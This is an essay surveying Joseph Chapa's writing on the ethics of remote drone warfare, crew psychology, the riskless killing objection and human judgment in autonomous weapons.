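# Joseph Chapa on the ethics of remote warfare and military AI

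## Chapa's career and the experience of remote aircraft crews

Joseph O. Chapa is an American philosopher and retired US Air Force officer who writes about the ethics of remote warfare and military artificial intelligence (AI). He flew the MQ-1 Predator, an armed drone whose crew sits on the ground, and logged more than 1,400 hours as a pilot and instructor pilot. He taught philosophy at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado and then went to Oxford, where he completed a doctorate in 2020 with a thesis called "The Limits of Liability in War", according to Marine Corps University's biography of him. From July 2021 he led the AI team of the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff. In February 2022, Leishman's *Joseph Chapa Promoted to Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer at Air Force* reported his move to that post, which he was the first to hold.

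He later taught at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in Quantico, Virginia, and served in the Strategic Studies Group of the Air Force's Chief of Staff. He wrote *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022) and *AI for the Rest of Us*, which Air University Press announced in August 2026. The press's author biography described him as "soon retiring", and he has since retired. The notes to *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*, an interview on the podcast Prosthetic Gods, give the date as October 1 and describe him as a postdoctoral colleague of the hosts. While in uniform, he wrote under the usual notice that his views were his own and not the Air Force's.

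### How a remote crew works

A Predator, or its larger successor the MQ-9 Reaper, needs a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras and the laser that guides missiles. They sit together in a ground control station, often in the United States, and fly the aircraft by satellite link over a country thousands of miles away. A mission intelligence coordinator works with them. Squadrons keep aircraft over the battlefield day and night, so crews work in shifts, then hand control to the next crew and go home to their families.

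Who decides on a strike depends on the mission. In close air support, where the aircraft helps troops on the ground, a joint terminal attack controller travels with those troops, briefs the crew on the target and clears them to fire. Chapa (2018) explains in *Inside Britain's Reaper Force* that this clearance is not an order. The pilot must also consent to releasing the weapon, so the ground force and the aircrew can each stop a strike. The article reviews *Reaper Force*, a book for which Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, interviewed British crews.

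In two of Lee's cases, the crew and the people they were supporting disagreed about whether to strike. In one, an armed man came out of a compound in a Taliban area as friendly troops approached. A strike would have met every formal requirement, but details seemed wrong to the crew, and the pilot held fire because he thought the man was a farmer. The controller told him that soldiers would die because of it. In the other case, the crew watched a sniper team fire repeatedly through a hole in a wall and practically begged for clearance to shoot. The ground commander kept to the rules of engagement and refused, and the snipers wounded a British soldier before it was over.

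The farmer's case depends on a rule from just war theory, the tradition of moral reasoning about when and how war may be fought. The rules for conduct within war are called *jus in bello*, and Chapa's 2024 lecture at a Providence magazine conference covers three of them. Discrimination allows attacks on combatants but not on non-combatants, so a navy may sink an aircraft carrier but not a cruise ship. Proportionality requires that an attack's expected good outweigh its expected harm, so a tank that is a fair target in open desert may not be one in a schoolyard full of children. Necessity requires using the least harmful way to achieve a justified objective. If one plan would kill an important enemy commander and one civilian, and another would kill the same commander and two civilians, both may be proportionate, but only the first meets the necessity rule.

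Chapa's thesis is about liability. A person is liable to harm if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed. For example, someone who drives a car bomb at a crowd is liable to be shot, but a hostage tied up in the back seat is not.

### The 2017 essay on "drone ethics"

By the mid-2010s a large literature applied these rules to the Predator and Reaper, but Chapa thought much of it had little evidence behind it. In *"Drone Ethics" and the Civil-Military Gap*, published in War on the Rocks in 2017, he uses two examples to argue that writers on the subject mostly cite one another because crews rarely speak in public. A chain of citations leads at best to a memoir or interview by one of a handful of former crew members, and at worst back to the scholar who started it.

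The first is "Bugsplat", the name of a Defense Department program. Medea Benjamin, founder of the anti-war group Code Pink, wrote in her 2013 book *Drone Warfare* that the program showed the dead as blobs resembling squashed insects, and that its name became in-house slang for drone deaths. Chapa replies that the program drew the expected pattern of blast and fragments from a given weapon on a given target, and showed no people. A bomb in an open field scatters its fragments fairly evenly. When a bomb hits a house, fragments fly out through the door and windows but hardly any pass through the concrete, so the resulting picture looks like an insect on a windshield. Planners used the program to reduce civilian casualties, and its name changed in 2003. The story still spread, and artists in Pakistan laid a giant portrait of a child on the ground for crews to see from above, calling the campaign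 "#notabugsplat".

"Squirters", the second example, is a real term for people running from a target. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson added in his 2016 book *Drone* that the word reflects an assumption that they urinate on themselves in terror. Chapa followed the footnote to a post on the London Review of Books blog, where the author had made the claim in parentheses and given no source. Chapa says the word comes from infrared video, in which people leaving a building look like water leaving a pricked balloon. The Air Force lists it among its standard radio abbreviations, for "a ground-borne object of interest departing the objective area", and aircrews of all kinds use it.

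The second example is hard to fault as source criticism, because Chapa traces the claim back to where the evidence for it ends. Two examples can't show how common this problem is in the literature, but he adds others, such as scholars who call the aircraft "semi-autonomous" when no part of the weapons release process is automated.

Neither correction does much to answer the worry about dehumanising language. Benjamin made claims about both where "Bugsplat" came from and how people used it, and Chapa's evidence bears only on its origin. A word with an innocent origin can still become a callous word for the dead. Chapa's account of "squirter" has a similar gap, since "ground-borne object of interest" is an even more impersonal way to describe a frightened person running from a building. He partly concedes the point when he says that how troops regard their enemies, and the foreigners among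 whom those enemies hide, is worth discussing, but not on the basis of a false etymology. That seems right, but the discussion is still needed.

Chapa blames both senior military leaders and authors for the bad literature. He says the leaders suppressed first-person accounts by putting security ahead of transparency. Without those accounts, authors wrote carelessly, sometimes treating openly polemical writing as journalism. He argues that readers should be sceptical, writers should check that a claim is true and not merely well cited, and people who know the work should talk about it more. As a start on the last of these, he points to short videos in which Air Force crews describe the campaign against Islamic State.

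Those videos show the weakness of the third remedy, because an employer with an interest in the answer chose the speakers and their topics. Serving crews can explain very well how the software worked, what a radio term means or who must consent before a missile leaves the aircraft, and an outsider who ignores them will get such things wrong. But even when honest, they are poor witnesses on whether the work makes people callous. They have careers, security clearances and friends to protect, and callous people seldom report that they are callous. Chapa recognizes the problem of selection in other people's work. He warns readers of *Reaper Force* that Lee asked crews for their most memorable experiences, so the book cannot show how often such things happen. The same caution applies to the conversations with Reaper crews that Chapa later collected.

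### The "PlayStation" charge

The best-known claim about how remote killing affects crews comes from Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In June 2010, Alston warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, as Reuters reported in *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings*. The idea is that crews who see people from a distance, on a screen, come to treat them as targets in a game.

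Chapa's reply, which he has made in several forms since, distinguishes physical distance from psychological distance. A fighter pilot who drops a bomb is a few miles from the target and gone within minutes. A Reaper crew may watch a house for days, see the family come and go, fire, and then stay to look at the result. Jean Otto, an epidemiologist who studied both groups, made the same comparison in Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, saying that remote pilots "witness the carnage", while pilots of manned aircraft "get out of there as soon as possible".

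First-hand accounts partly support this. Lee, watching a strike from inside a British ground control station, smelled burnt flesh that was not there, a memory of wounded soldiers he had looked after in 2003. A crew member called Toby fired at two Islamic State fighters and saw one throw himself over the other as the missile came in. He believed they were father and son, and the memory stayed with him. Joseph Campo, an Air Force colonel who interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members, examined whether such reactions depend on earlier combat experience. He found that earlier experience in traditional aircraft made no statistically significant difference to how crews responded emotionally to their first kill.

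Some former crew members describe the work very differently. In November 2015 four veterans of the US drone programme spoke publicly against it. One of them, the former sensor operator Michael Haas, told the Guardian that crews learned to think of targets as one thinks of ants underfoot, and that he had to kill part of his conscience to keep doing the job. By his account, then, crews did compare targets to insects, although the correction about "Bugsplat" might seem to rule that out. His account does not quite fit Alston's picture either, because the detachment he describes took effort and did not come automatically from working through a screen. Like the crews in the Air Force's videos, the four veterans are self-selected, though in the opposite direction. Together, the two groups' accounts show that both kinds of experience occur, but give little evidence of how common either is.

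Chapa's reply also leaves out that Alston was describing a risk, and chiefly in strikes directed by the CIA. Chapa's 2024 retelling turns this into a belief that crews would "necessarily" feel disconnected, which is much easier to refute, and he refutes it with evidence about Air Force crews. Crews who watch closely can also misjudge what they see, as happened in two cases where nothing suggests that the crews did not care. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, quoted Alston on a strike in Uruzgan province that killed at least 23 civilians. The US military's own inquiry found that the strike was based on erroneous intelligence from drone operators. Lee's book includes a British crew that in 2011 hit a vehicle they thought was full of explosives but that was carrying women and children.

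### What the stress studies measure

Chapa cites rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as proof that the charge is false. In 2017 he wrote that Predator and Reaper pilots suffer from it "at similar rates" to airmen on other major weapons systems. In the 2024 lecture he said that the share of remote crews at high risk for post-traumatic stress is "exactly the same" as among crews of fighters, bombers and other traditionally piloted aircraft.

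"Similar" is probably based on a study of medical records by Otto and the Air Force physician Bryant Webber, which Psychiatric News summarised in *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013). They compared all 709 remote pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who served between 2003 and 2011. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found no significant difference across 12 mental health outcomes.

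The Air Force's own psychologists, led by Wayne Chappelle, used anonymous questionnaires, which also reach people who never see a doctor. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) used a checklist of 17 symptoms, each scored from 1 to 5, and counted a total of 50 or more as high risk. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used the same checklist but counted everyone who reported the pattern of symptoms in the diagnostic manual, with at least one symptom of intrusion (such as disturbing memories), three of avoidance and two of arousal, all at moderate strength or worse. The two samples are so alike that they almost certainly come from one survey. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues,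 2019) studied crew members who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time.

| Study | People | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 survey, reported by Chappelle and colleagues (2014) | 670 crew, 39% response | Checklist score of 50 or more | 5% |
| 2012 survey, Chappelle and colleagues (2014) | 1,094 crew, 49% response | Checklist score of 50 or more | 1.57% |
| Probably the same survey, Chappelle and colleagues (2014) | 1,084 crew, 49% response | Symptom pattern in the manual's fourth edition | 4.3% |
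| Chappelle and colleagues (2019) | 715 crew exposed to trauma | Symptom pattern in the manual's fifth edition | 6.15% |

The rate nearly triples between the second row and the third because the counting rule changed, which is a reason to distrust any single figure. Studies using other methods produce an even wider range. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, an Air Force study that added clinical interviews, examined 85 operators from two squadrons and found no current case of PTSD due to remote warfare. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a recent review, cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army drone operators.

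None of the surveys in the table compared remote crews with fighter or bomber crews. In the 2010 survey, 5% of remote crews were at high risk, compared with 2% of non-combatant airmen at the same base. Otherwise, the psychologists compared their results with published rates for troops back from Iraq and Afghanistan, which were usually between 10% and 18%. Chapa's 2024 sentence seems to combine the questionnaires' term "high risk" with Otto and Webber's finding, from medical records, of no difference between remote and traditional pilots.

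Otto and Webber's findings about pilots support "similar" but not "exactly the same", because the study may have failed to detect a real difference. Fewer than 1% of the remote pilots, seven people at most, had a PTSD diagnosis. With so few cases, the study could have missed even a doubled rate. Pilots also have reason to avoid a diagnosis that may ground them.

Later records make the stronger wording even harder to defend. Between October 2003 and June 2019, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments, remote pilots had 0.44 times the rate of mental and behavioural health diagnoses in the rest of the Air Force, and pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed had 0.31 times that rate. The method counted anyone who had done both jobs as a remote pilot, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The other members of remote crews, such as sensor operators, had a rate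 of PTSD diagnoses about a third higher than the rest of the service. Chapa's 2017 sentence is about pilots, the group for which the evidence best supports it. The 2024 version covers the whole "warfighting community", for which it is probably wrong.

Even if the rates were equal, it is not clear what that would show about how crews regard killing. Fighter and bomber crews also kill from a distance, so equal rates would show only that remote crews are no more detached than other aviators. Stress also has other causes. Crews in the 2012 survey named short staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress, and none listed combat among the top ones. Those who worked more than 50 hours a week were about four times as likely to score 50 or more on the checklist. Someone indifferent to killing can still fall ill from night shifts, and a person who takes it very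 seriously may not lose any sleep.

In the 2019 study, the number of events in which bystanders were killed was a significant predictor of meeting the symptom criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews in general see their work as a game, although the result concerns the minority who fell ill and provides little evidence about the other 94%.

Crews' conduct is probably better evidence than their symptoms of whether they see their work as a game. Campo asked his interviewees whether they had ever stepped in to stop or delay a strike, and 22 said they had, each because they were convinced that obeying would almost certainly have harmed civilians. Chapa reports a similar case in *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* (2021). A controller under fire read out his own side's position as the target, and the crew noticed, checked and corrected him. These are crews' own reports of their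 better moments, and nobody seems to have counted how often a crew had doubts and fired anyway. Still, people who thought they were playing a game would have had little reason to hesitate.

The questionnaires also leave out moral injury, the lasting harm that can come from acting against one's own ethical beliefs. Haas's description is closer to moral injury than to PTSD. A survey of serving crews also misses people who have left. Tennies (2019), in the Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*, found that some intelligence analysts who had supported such missions reported insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Congress has since directed the Secretary of Defense, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, to study moral injury, PTSD, depression and burnout among remote crews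 and the analysts who support them.

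## Whether it is wrong to kill without personal risk

According to the riskless killing objection, soldiers may kill in war only because they are in danger themselves, so a crew that faces no danger may not kill, however seriously it takes killing. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, gave the objection its best-known form in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Armed drones were new at the time, and Kahn was writing about American warfare as a whole. In 1999 the United States had fought over Kosovo without losing anyone to enemy action, which was a first for the country according to Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*.

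### The objection

Kahn's argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. They fight because their governments sent them, so guilt cannot be what makes it permissible to kill them.
2. What makes it permissible is mutual danger. Each soldier threatens the other, so each kills in self-defence.
3. A force that fights without risk faces no such threat from the people it kills.
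4. Its members therefore lose the soldier's permission to kill and must behave like police.

The rules for using force are far stricter in policing than in war. Simpson (2015) explains in *Super soldiers and technological asymmetry* that a pilot at war may bomb an outpost whose occupants threaten nobody at that moment. A police officer may shoot only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life, and must otherwise try to make an arrest. Kahn adds that policing needs different institutions to control the decision to use force.

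Taken strictly, step 2 would make much of past warfare wrong, because armies have always tried to hit the enemy from somewhere safe. Kaempf, who argues along the same lines as Kahn, accepts that perfect symmetry between the two sides has probably never existed. He objects only to extreme cases, in which one side as a whole can kill without risking death, so whether a particular soldier is in danger doesn't affect his argument.

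M. Shane Riza, an Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, starts instead from the warrior ethos, the code of honour that soldiers profess. Handley's (2013) review of Riza's book, *Killing without Heart*, summarises its central thought as the idea that warriors must be willing to risk death as well as to kill, whereas remote crews only kill. Riza argues that personal striving gives war a meaning that limits what soldiers do to their opponents, and that fighting with impunity damages the mutual respect on which a lasting peace depends. Youra (2013), in *Drones Don't Change a Thing*, quotes Riza's comparison to a baseball no-hitter thrown by a pitching machine, which would impress nobody. Riza also warns of a "risk inversion", in which enemies who cannot reach the soldiers attack civilians instead.

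If Kahn is right, remote killing wrongs the person killed. Riza's appeal to honour shows at most that remote killing is unworthy of a warrior, and a crew could accept that and still be within its rights to kill remotely.

### Chapa's replies

Chapa discusses riskless warfare in the second chapter of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*. According to *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*, a review by the political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart in The Strategy Bridge, the book opens with a history of the Predator, and later chapters cover psychology, the choice of targets, the crew's dealings with controllers on the ground, virtue and the future.

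Chapa's main reply, according to Publishers Weekly (2022), is that war is not a duel. Duellists owe each other an equal chance, but he thinks soldiers don't. Christopher Kuennen (2023), an Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Joint Force Quarterly, says that Chapa defines war as a sometimes justified, always tragic defence of a political community. Chapa denies step 2 because he thinks the permission to kill comes from the injustice of the threat and doesn't depend on the danger to the defender.

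Chapa makes the argument behind this reply in his doctoral thesis, which he summarises in *Just War Traditions and Revisions* (2021). Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, held that soldiers on both sides are liable to attack as a class. Chapa sides with philosophers who judge liability by what each person has done. On his account, a soldier on the unjust side becomes liable by contributing to her side's threat, even if she never fires a shot. When she puts on a uniform and fills a post, she signals to the enemy that she is taking part. Her liability does not depend on whether she could have hurt the person who kills her.

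On Chapa's view, soldiers on the just side have done nothing to lose their rights, so a crew that kills them wrongs them, even if it has good reason to believe in its own cause. Kahn's account permits both sides to kill as long as they share the danger. Chapa can justify killing by a remote crew only if its war is just, although he would have to say the same of the infantry.

He also points out that submarines and intercontinental missiles had already forced people to revise their ideas of "real" war. This counts against Riza, who treats shared danger as part of what war has always been. It is a weaker objection to Kahn and Kaempf, because both weapons separated the combatants without making either side safe. Most of the men who served in German submarines in the Second World War died, and a missile silo is an obvious target for the other side's missiles.

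Chapa thinks remote aircraft are more than the next step after the longbow and the bomber. In 2018 he argued that they had reached a limit, since nobody can get further from a target than the other side of the earth. He expected this to change how people think about killing at a distance, though he did not call it a revolution.

Chapa had already answered Riza directly in 2016, in a paper with David Blair. They argued that Riza had misunderstood how remote aircraft relate to military history and to risk. Drawing on early just war writers, they proposed an ethos based on humility, charity and the idea of war as a last resort, none of which requires a person to be in danger.

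The book keeps more of the old ethos. Cronshaw (2024), an Australian Army chaplain, quotes Chapa's claim that Predator pilots, like Greek soldiers, must be willing to lose "their limbs, or even their lives" if the fight demands it. This seems weaker than the 2016 answer, because the job almost never tests that willingness and so it is hard to tell who has it.

### Two strikes

Suppose a Reaper crew sees a fighter setting up a machine gun above a road, with a friendly patrol ten minutes away. The fighter can't hurt the crew but is about to kill members of the patrol. If the patrol is there justly, the crew may fire in its defence. A police marksman on a roof may likewise shoot a man who is about to fire into a crowd, and nobody thinks the marksman must come within the gunman's range. Here Chapa accepts step 3 but denies that step 4 follows, because a threat to other people is enough.

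The reply is very strong in this case, and the critics have little need to resist it, since Kahn's police could also kill to stop an imminent attack. Remote crews were very safe during the war in Afghanistan, but the American force as a whole was not. Kaempf puts US military deaths there at 1,961 by August 2012.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser goes further than Chapa. Simpson cites Strawser's argument that states have a moral duty to use drones to reduce the risk to their own personnel. The argument applies only when the strike itself is justified. In that case, if two methods would work equally well, a commander who picks the more dangerous one endangers a pilot needlessly. This is a good answer to Riza, because honour looks like a poor reason to get someone killed. By Handley's account, Riza accepts a duty to protect one's own forces, but not to the point of replacing them altogether.

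Now suppose the crew is following a man driving through a country where the United States has no troops. Intelligence analysts believe he is planning a bombing. Chapa's reply still applies in principle, because the people the man might kill are also "others". According to Cronshaw, the book holds that attacks on such high-value targets must be discriminate, proportionate, and necessary to defeat an unjust threat and defend innocent people elsewhere. It is much harder to know whether this strike meets those conditions.

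The driver wears no uniform, so he has not given the signal that Chapa's account of liability relies on. The crew hasn't watched him set up a gun either, and is relying on other people's conclusions about him. If those conclusions are wrong, the crew is in the same position as a US patrol in Vietnam that Chapa imagines in his thesis. The patrol attacks people it has good reason to think are enemy fighters, then finds that they were not. In Chapa's view, the patrol's evidence justified the attack, but the attack still violated the victims' right not to be killed.

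A crew's safety makes the necessity test harder to pass, and so does having time to wait. Above the road, people would die if the crew waited. In the second case the crew may be able to wait for days, and because it is in no danger meanwhile, it can't plead the fear that excuses some soldiers' mistakes.

Personal risk to the attacker would not fix any of this. A commando who risked his life to reach the car and then shot the wrong man would have done him the same wrong. This is a good reason to think that Chapa is right to reject step 2, and that the real problem with such strikes is doubt about whether the target is liable. A review in The Intercept (2021) compared drone operators to executioners who carry out sentences without due process, and blamed the loss of reciprocity. But putting an executioner in danger would not give the condemned man a trial.

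The commando example doesn't answer the version of the objection defended by Neil Renic, a scholar of international relations. Paul Vicars, an Air Force officer, describes it in *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, his review of Renic's 2020 book for The Strategy Bridge. Renic requires only "structural" risk, meaning that each force as a whole endangers the other, even if the individual killer is in no danger. Structural risk explains why soldiers may bomb a barracks or a supply convoy whose occupants are not threatening anyone at the time.

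Renic argues that the three main accounts of killing in war all assume that each side endangers the other. Walzer's account makes uniformed soldiers liable to be killed as a class, while a rival account, close to Chapa's, makes them liable as individuals. The third treats the rules of war as a bargain that both sides accept to limit the damage. If a state fights with drones alone, he argues, the danger is no longer mutual and the rules stop making sense.

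Vicars replies that Renic has confused the rules of war with the definition of war. If drone-only killing is not war, it needs another justification, and the Obama administration offered one when it said that its targets posed a direct and significant threat to Americans. Vicars calls this a form of international policing. His reply defends the rules of war but does not necessarily justify the strikes, and he agrees that people should doubt wartime justifications for them.

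Kahn's argument, however, ended with policing, and Simpson finds two problems with it. If a stronger state must arrest its enemies, its personnel have to go near them and face danger again, but the absence of danger was supposed to be the reason for policing. Kahn's view also treats the stronger side as the police even when it is the aggressor. Chapa avoids both problems by making the permission to kill depend on an unjust threat. But his view then requires good evidence about each target, which the crew in the second case may not have.

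Christopher Coyne, an economist who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, quotes its conclusion that remote operations "can be just as discriminate, proportionate, and necessary" as those of traditionally piloted aircraft. That is probably true, but it is less reassuring about strikes that nobody would have risked a pilot to carry out.

### What remote killing costs, and the virtues it needs

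In 2018 Chapa argued that remote killing can be an act of sacrifice when the crew is defending someone else. His premises are that the crew takes on psychological risk and is motivated to a significant degree by something other than self-interest. Both are plausible for the crew above the road. The argument answers the charge that remote crews give up nothing. But the crew's sacrifice can't supply the permission to kill that Kahn thinks is missing, because a killer can also suffer after a wrongful killing, and perhaps suffers more.

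Chapa is most concerned about the harm of moral injury, and he thinks good character helps protect against it. In his 2019 essay *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, he recalls that readers judge Achilles for defiling Hector's body, not for killing him. Rinehart finds a similar idea in the book, that crews must respect human dignity partly to protect themselves. Self-protection is a strange reason for crews to respect the people they kill, but commanders may find it persuasive.

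The martial virtues are the character traits people need to do a military job well and rightly. The traditional ones are courage, loyalty and honour. In Kuennen's summary, Chapa says that the virtues needed in a ground control station depend on the task. Defending the community required different things of a Union infantryman at Gettysburg than it requires of a Reaper's sensor operator.

Cronshaw, whose favourite chapter this was, explains that remote crews may not need physical courage, but they need the moral courage to do what is right despite the consequences. They owe loyalty to the troops they support on the other side of the world and respect to the people in the target area. They also need more practical wisdom than some other soldiers, because what they see is often ambiguous.

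These virtues can conflict. When the British pilot held fire on the man he took for a farmer, loyalty to the troops seemed to favour the strike, and refusing the controller's request took moral courage. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019), on a book about military virtues, discusses a Reaper crew that refused a similar request. It argues that a system of rules alone can't capture why refusing a teammate may be good.

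Letting the military task define the virtues is a problem because loyalty and discipline make an army more effective whether its cause is good or bad, and neither does much for civilians on the other side. Chapa's list avoids this problem by including respect for human dignity, but the task alone doesn't obviously require that virtue. The requirement has to come from the moral limits on the task, so a crew needs some grasp of those limits as well as a good character.

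### Whether low-risk weapons make war too easy

A crew can be right to fire in defence of a patrol even if its government was too quick to send the patrol. Riza thinks robotic weapons will make governments quicker to use force, because leaders will find wars easier to wage and the public will find them easier to accept. Chapa accepts that this is a danger, and in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, he writes that war ought to remain a last resort but that remote weapons "threaten to make warfare commonplace".

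Youra replies that easy tactics do not make policy easy, since people still decide when and where to fight. They do, but what they stand to lose affects what they decide. *Ethics, Technology & War*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, warns that the new weapons could lead to more conflict by making it politically easier. Friedman, in *Drones, The Geneva Convention, and Other Ambiguous Goods*, points out that the Geneva Conventions, too, make each war less harmful to people. Anything that does this also increases the amount of war, and theory can't establish which effect is larger in general.

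It also matters which wars become more likely. Simpson mentions Beauchamp and Savulescu, who expect drones to make states more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons, which would be a gain if the interventions were good. He also reports Jai Galliott's less hopeful argument that a state with an enormous technological advantage can usually respond to aggression without full-scale combat, so it can rarely claim that war was its last resort. Galliott's argument has the merit of not requiring an estimate of how many wars there would otherwise be, and it uses the standard that Chapa himself accepts.

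Chapa's book analyses the US drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani near Baghdad airport in January 2020. According to Rinehart, Chapa recommends asking whether any target is a threat, and then whether force is proportionate and necessary to stop that threat. Reviewers do not report his verdict on this strike. Unlike the driver in the earlier example, Soleimani held a senior military post, so his role was not in doubt. The hard questions are the individual one of whether he posed a threat that only killing him could stop, and the strategic one of what would follow. The strike put the drone crew at no risk, but days later Iran retaliated by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 US troops suffered brain injuries.

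### The book's reception

Reviewers liked the book's treatment of the crews best and its treatment of policy least. Publishers Weekly called it nuanced and well informed but also "somewhat self-serving", with takeaways that "feel preordained". The reviewer complained that Chapa avoids the question of whether remote weapons will lead to "more wars more often". As a former Predator pilot, Chapa has an interest in finding that Predator pilots act rightly. That is no objection to his arguments about liability, which anyone can check, but it matters more where he relies on what crews have told him.

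Kirkus Reviews found the book challenging even for readers who had made up their minds, but also "dry and occasionally abstract". Rinehart thought it went deeper into the ethics of remote warfare than any other academic book, but she still wanted to know whether the United States had used remotely piloted aircraft ethically in the War on Terror, and to read more about sensor operators. Kuennen called it an important advance in professional ethics but thought it looked back too much at two decades of Air Force experience. He wanted to read how a cyber operator, for instance, could deliberate as a Reaper crew does.

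Coyne accepted Chapa's case against the "PlayStation" charge but raised two problems with relying on just war theory. The first is how to count harms such as fear. Coyne quoted David Rohde, a journalist the Taliban held prisoner for seven months. Rohde called the drones overhead terrifying because nobody on the ground could tell whom they were tracking. Innocent people also lived under those drones. The second problem is that those who choose war tend to see their own cause as just, and the theory has no rule for who decides when others disagree.

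Chapa comes closest to an answer near the end of the book, where he writes that everyone from army privates to elected civilians will need more training in ethics. Training might well make leaders think harder before they use force, but it would not give anyone else the power to stop them. Kahn had asked in 2002 for institutions with some control over the decision to use force.

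## Human judgment and autonomous weapons

A Reaper crew that doubts its evidence can wait, look again or refuse to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so someone who has doubts after launch can't stop it. Chapa's 2021 chapter for E-International Relations, *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, is mostly about pilots and sensor operators, but it ends by advising people who build military AI to ask both which tasks they can automate and where on the battlefield they ought to preserve human judgment.

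### How far judgment is from the battlefield

The chapter introduces the term "phronetic distance", from *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom used to judge what to do in the circumstances. Chapa defines it as the relative distance between the battlefield and the point where someone applies human judgment. Unlike psychological distance, which concerns the war's effects on the crew, phronetic distance concerns the crew's ability to influence the war.

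Phronetic distance has usually grown with physical distance. A longbowman at Agincourt couldn't steer his arrow once he released it, but it flew for only a few seconds. In 1998 the US Navy fired cruise missiles from the Arabian Sea at a site near Khost in Afghanistan, where it expected to find Osama bin Laden. Chapa says such missiles fly for four to six hours. Nobody could redirect them in flight, and bin Laden had decided on the road to go to Kabul instead. In the 2011 raid that killed him, by contrast, the second helicopter's pilot saw the first come down hard inside the compound and chose to land outside the walls.

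The Reaper is an exception to this pattern, because its crew is thousands of miles away but can still watch and change its mind. Chapa compares this crew with the crew of an ordinary aircraft, and doesn't claim that it sees as well as a soldier on the ground. He adds that either aircrew can use its judgment only if commanders allow it to.

Chapa's best example involves a pilot he calls Captain Shaun, who was flying an MC-12, a crewed, unarmed surveillance plane, over Afghanistan. Analysts and troops watching his video feed reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert under a road, and began to prepare an attack by another aircraft. It "didn't feel right" to Shaun's crew, who held up the process several times. Then the two people walked up to a pair of adults, and the difference in size showed that the two were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert so water could flow.

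A rule against attacking civilians would not have saved them, because the people applying it believed they were looking at bombers. The crew judged that the evidence was not yet good enough and that they should wait for more. It is hard to write a rule for when to distrust what everyone else is reporting. But people both made and corrected this mistake, and software that estimated height from the video might have caught it sooner.

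The case of the controller who read out his own side's position is weaker evidence for keeping a human involved than the account of Lieutenant Clifton, a Reaper pilot. The pilot in the first case told Chapa that a robot would simply shoot at whatever coordinates it received, but a machine could check them against a list of friendly positions. Clifton questioned three strikes that he says "would have been legal" because he wanted more details, and each time the controller agreed to hold off. A machine that checked only for legality would have fired. Clifton's account also counts against a prediction that Chapa quotes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who expected remote operators to follow orders more readily because they are not in danger.

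An autonomous weapon can react to events after launch, but no person's judgment guides the reaction. In this respect, it is closer to the cruise missile than to the Reaper.

### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Officials often answer such worries by promising that there will always be a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's actions before it takes them. Chapa published two essays against the phrase in 2024. The Institute for Future Conflict published "Please Stop Saying 'Human In-The-Loop'" in September, and *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Systems Is Necessary?* appeared in Providence in November.

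In his Providence essay, Chapa objects that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify which loop. His example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. There is a human in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the interception.

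This is a good objection to the phrase "human in the loop", but not to the requirement people usually mean by it. Someone who wants a human in the loop can instead require that a person choose every target. The AMRAAM meets that requirement because the pilot chose the target aircraft, but a weapon that searches an area for anything resembling a tank does not.

Chapa also objects that the phrase takes the machine's task as the starting point and fits the human in afterward. He would define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can best help. In the culvert case, the human task was to decide whether two people were liable to be attacked. A machine could have helped by measuring them or searching earlier video for signs of digging. This is a better way to design a system, but it doesn't settle which tasks must stay with people no matter how good machines become.

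Others reach similar views. A British training card for defence project teams, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, repeats the missile example almost word for word and lists six positions a human can have, including "beside" and "after" the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for "meaningful human control" as the standard for the Pentagon. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* questions whether people in the loop can exercise appropriate judgment when they work with an AI system, a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the loop. A person can meet the requirement for a human in the loop by approving whatever the machine proposes, without adding any judgment.

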